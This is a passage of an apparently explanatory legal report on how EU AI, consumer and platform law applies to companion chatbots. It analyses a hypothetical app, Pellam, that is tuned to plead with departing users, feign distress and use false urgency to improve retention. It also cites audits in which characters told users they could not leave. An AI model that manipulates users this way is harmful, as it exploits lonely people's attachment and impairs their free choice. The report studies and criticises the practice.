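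A company that retrains somebody else's generative system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm. The original provider remains responsible for the original system.

Users who write characters for an app are normally neither providers nor deployers, because the Act excludes purely personal activity. The exclusion ends once a user regularly earns money from the activity. It never covers the company that runs the app, so Character.AI would still be subject to Article 5 if a user wrote a clingy character.

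The duty to comply with Article 5 continues after launch, so it covers an update that makes a character needier. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but the Commission explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An A/B test on paying users is therefore subject to Article 5. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce.

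### The 2026 review

The Act requires the European Commission to consider each year whether the list of bans in Article 5 needs changing. The first result was the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May. To justify a new ban, the Commission looked for a harmful practice that neither Article 5 nor other EU laws addressed.

The Commission proposed no new ban on dark patterns, addictive design or AI companions. It concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) already cover the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs, and that consumer and platform law may cover others. Companions and mental-support chatbots may fall under the same two bans if they manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way. The Commission promised to monitor both areas and collect more evidence.

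Saying that a companion is potentially covered if it meets the ban's conditions only restates the ban. The Commission did not apply the conditions to any real app or explain when attachment becomes significant harm.

Its evidence was also poorly suited to finding gradual dependence. It relied heavily on a database of 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, which an AI system compiles from public sources, mostly news stories. A person who slowly stops seeing friends does not make the news the way a suicide can.

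The Commission also consulted the public, and slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses suggested new bans. It counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for a change, chiefly because the bans were so new. Enforcement had not yet begun, and the Commission admitted that it could not properly evaluate the bans until they had been in use for longer.

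The review did find one gap. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, because these systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to cover them but didn't change the wording of the manipulation bans.

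Under the new bans, an authority does not have to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm, the hardest parts of Article 5(1)(a). A provider is in breach if the system exists to make the banned material, or if its design makes that material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Legislators could have described farewell pleas in similar terms, since auditors can reproduce them by the hundred, but they evidently saw intimate deepfakes as a much clearer and more urgent wrong.

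### Reading emotions and displaying them

The Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover affective steering, such as a chatbot writing that it misses the user, because this displays emotion rather than detecting it. The rules apply only to systems that infer people's emotions, such as whether a user is sad, from biometric data.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Unlike biometric data under EU data protection law, they don't have to identify the person. Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system infers an emotion from it, such as happiness.

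The way someone types can be biometric, unlike the content of a written message, so a text-only app would come under the rules if it inferred agitation from the rhythm of a user's keystrokes.

| What the chatbot does | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Writes that it misses the user | No |
| Infers from the user's words that they are lonely | No |
| Infers from typing rhythm that the user is agitated | Yes |
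| Turns speech into text and responds only to the words | Probably not |
| Infers from a shaky voice that the user is upset | Yes |

Pellam stays outside these rules because it works entirely in text. A tremor in a user's voice triggers the rules, but a message such as "I can't bear being alone tonight" does not, even though it reveals more to the operator about the user's feelings. The Act's drafters were worried that systems that read faces and voices are unreliable, intrusive and prone to discrimination. Reliability is much less of a concern when people describe their own feelings in words.

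A voice companion might be different. One that converts speech to text and discards the sound is in much the same position as Pellam, but one that analyses tone to detect sadness and then becomes more affectionate is an emotion recognition system.

The difficult case is a model that processes sound directly and happens to respond more gently to a trembling voice, though nobody built a separate emotion detector. The operator could argue that the system's purpose is not to infer emotion. That argument would fail if the system were advertised as a companion that can hear how you feel, because the Act determines intended purpose partly from marketing. In a footnote about the workplace ban, the Commission also suggests that the ability to infer emotions may be enough when a company puts the technology on the market.

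The Act's rules on emotion recognition depend on where people use it. Article 5(1)(f) bans it in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system can breach this ban without manipulating anyone or causing significant harm. An employer that gave staff a voice companion that inferred stress would probably break the ban, even if it meant well, because the Commission says the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or detecting burnout. A school could not require pupils to use a language app that reads their emotions, but pupils could choose to use the same app at home.

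Everywhere else, emotion recognition is lawful but high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and manage risks, control data quality and make human oversight possible, among other duties. These requirements could restrain a voice companion more effectively than the manipulation ban because they apply before anyone has proved harm. But an operator could avoid them by removing the voice analysis and leaving the character as needy as before.

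Reading emotions can also strengthen a case under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission considers it manipulation for a company to secretly infer consumers' emotions and offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A companion chatbot that waited until its user sounded desperate before offering a subscription would be doing something similar. If it chose the moment based on the user's text, it would not be an emotion recognition system, but it could still be manipulative.

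### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers of emotion recognition systems must tell the people exposed to such a system that it is operating. In both cases, people must receive clear information no later than the first interaction.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. This helps identify a chatbot's words if someone copies them elsewhere, but it does little for a person using the app who already knows a chatbot wrote them.

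None of these duties requires an operator to reveal how or why it has tuned a character's emotions. Pellam could comply with the chatbot rule by displaying "You are talking to an AI" on its first screen. Its users would then know that the character is artificial, but not that the operator had tested the character's complaints of suffering and found that more people stayed. The Commission lists reducing manipulation among the aims of Article 50. The label may well help against impersonation or fraud, but most users of a companion app already know they are talking to an AI.

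### Dates, fines and authorities

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates. The dates that matter for chatbots are below, with the maximum fines from Article 99 of the Act.

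| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploitation, and emotion recognition at work or in education | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| New bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
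| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies the limit is the higher of the two amounts, and for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower. A companion-chatbot start-up with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €350,000 for breaking the manipulation ban, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €700 million.

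The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office, within the Commission, now generally has sole responsibility for AI systems built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and for those embedded in the largest online platforms. That should include ChatGPT and Meta's characters on Instagram. Pellam runs on another company's model, so a national authority would handle its case. Anyone with grounds to think Pellam had broken the law could file a complaint.

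## EU consumer law and dark-pattern rules

A chatbot's plea that delays a user's goodbye by 80 seconds probably does too little harm to breach Article 5 of the AI Act. Under EU consumer law, an authority must show that a company misled or pressured consumers in a way likely to change a decision about a product, but it doesn't have to show significant harm.

The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has written into national law. It covers whatever a trader does, says or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It applies before, during and after a sale, and to foreign companies that target consumers in the EU. A companion character's messages are part of the product the operator supplies, so the Directive can apply to a message sent years after the user signed up.

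The Directive protects only people's economic interests. A user who loses sleep over a character has grounds for complaint under it only if the operator's conduct also affected a decision they made about the app.

### The layers of the Directive

The Directive's rules run from the very specific to the very general, and breaking any one of them is enough.

| Layer | What the trader does | What an authority must show about the effect |
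|---|---|---|
| Blacklist (Annex I) | Uses a practice on a fixed list | Nothing |
| Misleading practices (Articles 6 and 7) | Deceives consumers, or leaves out information they need | The average consumer is likely to make a different transactional decision |
| Aggressive practices (Articles 8 and 9) | Uses harassment, coercion or undue influence | The same, through a significant loss of free choice |
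| General clause (Article 5) | Falls short of professional diligence | The practice is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour |

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in the same field. Material distortion has nearly the same meaning as in the AI Act.

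In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given a customer a wrong date, which led him to cancel too late and pay for a few extra days. The Court held that this was a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one person. By the same reasoning, an operator could not escape the rules on misleading practices by showing that its chatbot had learned a false claim from a reward model.

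### The average consumer and Compass Banca

Outside the blacklist, an authority normally has to consider the average consumer, whom the Court describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Because this standard is legal rather than statistical, judges can decide what such a person would do without commissioning a survey. The standard tends to help companies, because a circumspect person would presumably close an app despite pleas to stay.

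In Compass Banca (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court considered how this standard fits with research on human error. An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian consumer authority treated this as an aggressive practice, reasoning that customers might think they needed the insurance to get the loan. An Italian court then asked whether the "average consumer" should reflect the finding that people decide with limited information and make predictable mistakes.

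The Court kept its definition but added that the definition does not rule out cognitive biases impairing someone's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not always unfair, so the authority had to look at the facts. If the authority found the practice unfair, it could require the bank to leave a reasonable pause between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

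After this ruling, an operator can't defend a message like "before you go, I want to say one more thing" solely by arguing that a sensible adult would ignore it. Such messages kept ordinary adults chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, partly through curiosity. An authority could present this as evidence of a bias that affects reasonably careful people. It would still have to argue that the message impaired their decision rather than just giving them a reason to stay.

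The pause is also a useful precedent. An authority that objected to how an app responds to goodbyes could order the operator to make it accept a user's first goodbye, without restricting the rest of the product.

### Vulnerable and lonely consumers

The Directive gives extra protection to any clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. The authority then judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group instead of the average consumer. A practice that would have little effect on most adults can therefore be unfair because of its effect on teenagers.

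The Directive does not list loneliness as a cause of vulnerability, but in its 2021 guidance the European Commission treats the list as open and says vulnerability depends on a person's situation. Where a practice is highly personalised, the Commission accepts that it can be assessed from the point of view of the single person it targets. A companion chatbot that remembers a year of a user's confidences is highly personalised.

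The Commission interprets consumer law as more protective of lonely people than the AI Act, under which it excludes loneliness from the protected "social or economic situation". The difference is defensible because the AI Act carries higher fines, though neither interpretation binds the courts.

### Staying in a chat as a transactional decision

Unless a practice is blacklisted, it is prohibited only if it is likely to affect a transactional decision. The Directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing also counts.

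A Pellam subscriber who considers cancelling and doesn't has plainly made such a decision, but it is less clear that a free user makes one by staying for three more messages.

The Court has interpreted "transactional decision" broadly. In the Trento Sviluppo case (2013), an Italian supermarket advertised a cheap laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The Court held that the decision to enter the shop was itself transactional because it was directly related to the decision to buy. The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and includes the decision to keep using an online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed.

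The comparison with a shop works fairly well for a free companion chatbot. A shopkeeper wants people to come in and browse because some of them will buy, and Pellam's operator keeps free users chatting because some of them later subscribe. If an app carries advertising, the link between use and revenue is more direct, since the operator can sell every extra minute to advertisers.

A drawback of the broad reading is that almost anything that makes an app more enjoyable would influence a transactional decision, because every further minute of use would reflect one. An authority would have to rely on the other conditions, such as deception or pressure, to distinguish manipulation from good entertainment.

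The argument that continued use is a transactional decision is stronger when the evidence covers a longer period. Pellam's test measured use after 30 days, and keeping a product for a month is much closer to the Directive's wording than lingering for 80 seconds.

### Pellam and the blacklist

None of Pellam's three settings clearly matches an item on the blacklist, though some items come close.

Item 7 bans trying to rush consumers into a decision by falsely stating that a product, or particular terms for it, will be available only for a very limited time. Pellam's urgency line, "don't go yet, I have something to tell you", also makes the present moment seem like the last chance, but it doesn't state that Pellam or any offer is about to end. If the character falsely told users that the subscription was half price for only the next ten minutes, item 7 would apply.

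Item 30 bans explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. Pellam's neediness relies on the same kind of guilt, but the item doesn't cover it because the character is not the trader, suffering is not the loss of a job or livelihood, and a user who goes to bed is not refusing to buy anything. A message such as "If you cancel, they'll delete me" would come closer to the banned conduct, though an operator could still argue that software has no livelihood to lose.

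Two other items are relevant to real companion apps:

- **Item 24** bans creating the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. Some characters in the farewell audit wrote that the user was not allowed to go, but an app has no premises and the user was not being asked to sign.
- **Item 26** bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by remote media. It could apply to a character that keeps messaging someone who has left, if the messages try to sell something and the person doesn't want them.

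Courts have little room to interpret these items broadly, because the list is exhaustive and a listed practice is unfair without any proof of its effects. The ban on livelihood appeals still matters as a precedent for legislators, because the EU banned one appeal to pity outright in 2005 without evidence that it harmed anyone.

### False claims and missing information

Each setting fares differently under the remaining layers. The table gives the likely result for an average adult user.

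| Setting | Misleading | Aggressive | General clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Weak case | No | Weak case |
| Urgency | Good case if the promise is empty | Weak for one plea, better for several | Good case |
| Neediness | Plausible | Plausible for attached users | Good case |

A false claim can be misleading under Article 6 if it concerns a subject such as the product's nature or main characteristics. The claim that a character suffers when left alone is about the product's nature. Authorities can also require a trader to prove its factual claims, and Pellam's operator would find this one very hard to prove.

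The operator's best defence is that no reasonably observant adult takes the claim literally. The Directive allows ordinary advertising exaggeration, and most users of a companion app know they are talking to software. But people seriously debate whether AI systems have feelings, so a user who half believes the character is not foolish.

A chatbot that says "I have something to tell you" can always make the statement true by producing something once the user answers. Under Article 6, however, a factually correct statement can still mislead through its overall presentation. A user who stays for important news and gets small talk has a reasonable complaint.

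Article 7, on omissions, requires traders to give the information an average consumer needs for an informed decision, and to reveal the commercial purpose of a practice if the context doesn't make it apparent. Users know that Pellam is a business, but they probably don't know that the character's distress at bedtime comes from a line the operator put in the prompt and tested for its effect on retention. An advertisement that looks like a news story is unlawful for a similar reason, since people judge it differently once they know who wrote it and why.

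Warmth is the hardest to challenge under these rules. A chatbot's message "I've been thinking about you" is false, but it resembles the pet names and compliments that users came for, and few would cancel if they learned it was not literally true.

### Pressure and undue influence

A practice is aggressive only if it impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. To decide whether it does, an authority considers factors such as the timing and persistence of the pressure, threatening language, obstacles to ending a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

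The Court dealt with milder pressure in 2019, in a case about Orange Polska, a Polish telephone company whose couriers brought contracts to people's homes and expected them to sign on the spot. It held that this alone was not undue influence, but could become so if the courier added pressure, for example by telling the customer that refusing to sign might get the courier a bad assessment from his employer.

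That example closely resembles Pellam's neediness. The courier makes the customer feel responsible for someone else's trouble without threatening them, though the courier's trouble, unlike Pellam's, could be real.

An authority would also have to identify a position of power. Pellam's operator can, whenever it likes, change or remove a character that some users love. Replika's users learned in February 2023 how much power this gives a company. But someone who downloaded Pellam yesterday can leave without losing much, so the same plea could be aggressive towards one user and only irritating to another.

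The farewell experiments are little help in judging the effect on attached users, because no participant had known the character for long. An authority could instead use the operator's logs to compare how often new and long-standing users stay after the same plea.

It is uncertain whether a company is "aware" of a user's misfortune when only its software has recorded it. Suppose a user tells a companion about a bereavement, the app stores it as a memory, and the character brings it up when the user tries to cancel. A salesman who did this would be knowingly exploiting a misfortune. A company that designed the memory to make conversations more engaging would find it hard to deny that it was aware.

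If urgency or neediness weren't covered by these rules, the general clause would still apply. A careful operator that discovered its character was pleading with people who wanted to leave would check whether they resented it, and Pellam's operator didn't check. Flourish's clean record in the farewell audit shows that a company can do without such pleas. Because the standard is honest practice, the fact that many competitors use them wouldn't by itself be a defence.

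The operator's A/B test would be useful evidence of distortion, though it can't separate the effect of the pleas from that of lawful affection.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, restricts dark patterns. It bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule covers effects as well as intentions, and an authority need not prove harm. It would fit a chatbot's pleas for a user not to leave, but it has two large gaps.

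The rule binds only online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public at their request. A private chatbot conversation is not disseminated to the public, and the user has not asked the company to publish the chatbot's replies. A service is also not a platform if public sharing is only a minor feature.

| Service | Online platform? |
|---|---|
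| Pellam, with private chats and one character per user | No |
| A general assistant that answers privately | Probably not |
| Character.AI, whose users publish characters for others | Probably |
| Meta's characters inside Instagram | Probably, as part of Instagram |

A company can therefore avoid Article 25 by writing all the characters itself. This is a poor way to separate manipulative products from harmless ones, because a plea from a company's own character puts at least as much pressure on users as one from a character written by a stranger. Article 25 also exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million, which would include many companion start-ups.

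The other gap is that Article 25 does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. If "covers" means everything within the Directive's scope, Article 25 hardly ever protects ordinary consumers, because most of what a platform does to them is a commercial practice. Under a narrower reading, Article 25 would apply to more practices, such as manipulation that affects no transactional decision.

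The more readily courts accept that staying in a chat is a transactional decision, the more of a chatbot's pleas to stay will fall under consumer law instead of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission explains that the Directive dates from before the "data and attention economy". The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply in every member state without national versions. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing blacklist, so most of the case against Pellam would survive.

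The change of form is also meant to let the Commission investigate some large cases itself, since it can enforce only rules that apply directly, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

Two of the proposed changes would write the Commission's 2021 interpretation into law. Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Article 5(3) would recognise that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as fixed categories such as age. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome both as clarifications of existing law.

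Article 3(3) would remove one of Pellam's better defences. Article 5(3) protects fewer consumers than it first appears to, because the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent widower who talks to nobody but the chatbot might qualify. Someone who is mildly lonely after moving to a new city probably would not, although a companion app may appeal to both for the same reason.

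### A model's words as an interface

Article 10, the main new prohibition, bars traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the new rule would bind every trader with an online interface, so it would cover Pellam whether or not Pellam is a platform.

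A breach of Article 10, like a breach of any of the nearly twenty new digital obligations, would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to prove separately that the operator had fallen short of professional diligence. The authority might still have to show some distortion, because the phrase "otherwise materially distort" suggests that deception and manipulation are forms of distortion.

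Whether Article 10 would cover a chatbot's pleas depends on what counts as an interface. The Digital Services Act defines one as any software, including websites and apps. If courts apply that definition, Pellam's whole app is an interface, and having the character plead with departing users is part of how the operator runs it. People do nearly everything in a chatbot by talking to the model, so it would be strange to regulate the colour of the exit button but not the character's pleas to stay.

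An operator could argue that an interface is the arrangement of screens and choices, and that the conversation is content shown inside it. The plot of a novel, for example, is not part of an e-reader's interface. This argument is stronger for a story the user has asked for than for a chatbot's reply to a user who says "I need to sleep".

The new blacklist of deceptive designs gives that operator some support, because its examples mostly concern shopping. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) revealed the list two days before the proposal came out. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian report on the same draft, sets out all ten items. Most involve hidden prices, false scarcity, pre-selected extras or difficult cancellation, and none mentions affection, guilt or a character's suffering. Three could still catch some emotional pressure:

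- **Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.** This would cover a character that shames someone for declining a subscription. It fits a goodbye less well, since leaving a chat is not obviously the refusal of an offer.
- **Constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made.** This is the closest match to a farewell plea. One "don't go yet" is hardly constant, but a character that pleads again after a second and third goodbye might qualify.
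- **Misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user.** Companion apps send messages in a character's name to people who have left. The result would depend on whether a fictional character counts as "someone".

Under the leaked wording, Pellam's urgency could be prohibited if the character kept it up, but its neediness would mostly fall outside the list. If the aim is to protect attached users, the list should target neediness more than urgency, because those users are the most likely to believe the character is suffering.

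The Commission could fix this later, because it would have the power to add deceptive designs to the list through delegated acts, without a new law. An item such as "simulating distress when a consumer tries to leave" would be short and easy to audit. The blog predicts a dispute over the limits of this power, because under the EU treaties only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including non-digital practices.

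### An off switch for addictive features

The Commission proposed an opt-out from addictive design rather than a ban, at least for adults. According to Stanciuc's summary in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), services would have to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or that the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Examples include infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos, and streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has used an app.

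According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal about children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The draft also addressed AI companions directly. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese newspaper report (张, 2026), users would have been able to switch off features through which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to keep them interacting. This fairly describes affective steering for retention, and the provision would require no proof that the user was deceived, pressured or harmed.

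Such a switch is harder to build for a personality than for a video player. Automatic playback is a separate piece of code that a company can disable for one person. Pellam's urgency and neediness are lines in a system prompt, so the operator could delete them for anyone who asked. But its warmth came from fine-tuning and is spread through the whole model. To turn that off, the operator would have to run a second, less warm model or suppress the trait with a steering vector.

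It is also unclear what "off" should mean for an app that sells a simulated relationship. Without the relationship, Pellam would be a different app, and few people would pay for it. Separate controls would be more useful, because a user could turn off the pleading without losing the pet names.

Article 29 of the proposal would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including through interface design. If a user turned down a character's neediness and the character replied that this hurt, the operator would probably be breaking that article. The proposal would also require online cancellation in a few clicks, so subscribers could leave without telling the character.

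### Objections to the proposal

*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports criticism that the off switch does too little, along with the Commission's defence. The features stay on until the user finds the switch, and Katarina Barley, a social democrat in the European Parliament, wants them off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, expects another "stupid cookie banner" that people click away on every visit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, accepts that addictive design can harm adults but points out that many like some of these features, such as streaks that help them exercise or learn a language. She promises that the switch will be very visible.

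Virkkunen's argument is persuasive for warmth, which many users of companion apps want and which has no proven effect on their wellbeing. It is much weaker for neediness. Some people write clingy characters for themselves, but an app could leave neediness off by default and let them turn it on. Defaults matter more in companion apps than in most products, because a user who has become attached to a character may feel unkind making it less needy.

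In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal still leaves too much to users. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, also objects to rules that protect only minors, arguing that the law should ban a practice for everybody if it harms everybody. This would also avoid more age checks. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief written before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, companies will replace each feature that users switch off with another that has the same effect.

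ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, makes the opposite complaint. It calls addictive design a made-up category, says there is no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and accuses the Commission of confusing addiction with engagement. It argues that a gripping book or television series might also be addictive under the proposal's definition.

Research on chatbots partly supports this objection, since nobody has shown that a warmer manner leaves users worse off. But an off switch doesn't need clinical proof, because wanting a character to stop pleading at bedtime is reason enough, even for someone who isn't ill. The objection is stronger against the threshold, because a company can't easily predict which features will lead to "compulsive" use, and a cautious one might offer switches for everything.

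The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year and cost companies €678 million a year. The detriment figure includes time lost to unfair practices, which is relevant to companion apps because a free user who stays against their better judgment loses time but no money. But the total covers practices ranging from subscription traps to hidden prices, so it offers little guidance on what a rule about chatbots would achieve.

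Members of Parliament have also questioned the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers, which the proposal keeps. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, told the consumer protection committee that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk. The farewell experiments, whose participants were ordinary adults, support her view.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and either can seek changes. The new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the blog describes as short for a law that would make companies across the EU redesign their interfaces. Until then, the 2005 Directive remains in force.

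## Enforcement in Europe

European authorities have acted against a companion app, two video games and TikTok, partly out of concern for vulnerable users. No authority treated a product's emotional manner as the offence, but some of their reasoning would apply to a chatbot tuned to keep people from leaving. The TikTok cases are the most similar to that situation.

### Replika in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika on 2 February 2023 after journalists tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile adults. According to the order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who said they were underage, and some app store reviewers complained of inappropriate sexual content.

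The order touches on emotional influence only once. Luka, the company behind Replika, advertised the app as a way to improve one's mood, calm anxiety and find love. The Garante reasoned that these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people because they mostly act on a person's mood. But it did not examine how the chatbot tried to affect anyone's mood. It based the block on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to explain how they use it.

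The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order covered everyone because Luka could not tell children from adults. A companion app can't hold a conversation without processing what the user writes, so Luka had to shut Italian users out, and it did so promptly. A data protection authority can therefore take a companion app offline quickly, without proving manipulation or significant harm.

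In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to show people an updated privacy policy before they registered, add an age check, and stop children from trying again with a different birth date after it turned them away. It also had to make it easy for users to exercise their data rights and submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Only the flagging plan concerned what the chatbot wrote, and it relied on users to notice the problem.

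Luka also offered to change the character for Italy, proposing a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content. It argued that the payment card would serve as an extra age check. The Garante recorded the proposal in its final decision but did not discuss whether a company should sell romance as an upgrade, which an authority worried about emotional dependence might have asked.

### The fine and the appeal

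That decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found three groups of breaches in the service as it stood on the day of the block. The Garante also checked what Luka had fixed since then.

| Breach on 2 February 2023 | GDPR articles | What Luka still had to fix in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including training its model | 5(1)(a) and 6 | Nothing |
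| The privacy policy was incomplete, partly misleading and only in English | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Language, storage periods and a confusing passage about sending data to the US |
| Replika had no age checks, at registration or later | 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | Loopholes, such as registering again in a private browser window |

Luka did not respond to the formal charges or ask for a hearing. The Garante still dropped one allegation, about children's consent, because Replika was officially for adults and Luka therefore had no duty to establish a legal basis for using children's data.

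The published decision leaves out the size of the fine, but the Garante's *AI* press release of 19 May 2025 gives it as €5 million. Luka appealed, and in May 2026 the Garante's website still listed the appeal as pending.

The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. A judgment from the Tribunale di Roma (2026) records that a judge suspended that fine in March 2025, and Beeble, a company blog, reports that the court cancelled it a year later. One of OpenAI's many arguments was that the Garante misapplied Articles 24 and 25(1), which also underlie the finding on Replika's age checks. If the court accepted that argument, its reasoning could help Luka.

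### Training data as a route to emotional tuning

The most relevant part of the Replika decision describes how Luka improved its model. Luka told the Garante that it used reactions such as "love", "funny" and "meaningless", users' satisfaction ratings for conversations, and the surrounding snippets of chat. Meta trained on a similar signal when it rewarded its chatbot for hearts, which made the chatbot bubblier. The Garante asked whether Luka had identified a legal basis for using the data and told users about it, but not how the training had affected the chatbot's manner.

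Luka said it had stripped the snippets of anything that could identify a person. It also claimed a "legitimate interest" in using them. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a legitimate aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The Garante noted that Luka did not argue any of these points in its impact assessment.

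An authority could use the last part of that test against affective steering. If an operator trained a character on what lonely users had confided, to make the character harder to leave, the operator would have to explain why its interest in keeping those users outweighed their interest in leaving freely. Such training would be much harder to defend than using the same chats to filter out abuse.

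The argument is weaker against Pellam's urgency and neediness, because writing them into a system prompt required no user data. The A/B test did require it, so the GDPR would apply to measuring who stayed. But even if the Garante banned that measurement, the pleas could remain.

The Garante opened a second inquiry into Luka in May 2025, this time about the whole life cycle of Replika's model. It asked what data Luka trains on, how it anonymises that data and how it assesses the risks. These questions are still about data, but they could lead the Garante to examine how the training affects users.

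### Pressure on children in Fortnite and Star Stable

Consumer authorities have been more willing to treat a product's design as a form of pressure. In 2024 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) fined Epic Games a total of €1,125,000 over Fortnite, a video game with a shop for virtual items, and ordered it to change the shop.

ACM objected to advertisements that told children to buy (for example, "Get it now"), to misleading countdown timers on items for sale, and to design choices that exploited children's vulnerability. Directly urging children to buy is on the EU's blacklist of unfair practices, and ACM called it illegal "under all circumstances", according to Briefly's *Dutch fine Fortnite maker for 'pressuring' kids with ads*. The exploitative design choices broke the more general duty of professional diligence.

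Epic appealed but no longer disputed the finding on the timers or the size of the fines. On 14 January 2026 the court upheld ACM's decision on every point (ACM, *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam*). The judges held that ACM was right to assess the shop from the perspective of children under 18. Epic had already changed the game to comply, and either side could still appeal to a higher court.

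The blacklist finding would also apply to a companion character that told a child to buy a subscription, however affectionately. It would not cover "don't go yet", because staying in a chat isn't a purchase. The timers are more like Pellam's urgency, since a misleading countdown and an empty promise of news both give people a false reason to act now. But a delayed goodbye may not involve a transactional decision, as a shop's timer plainly does.

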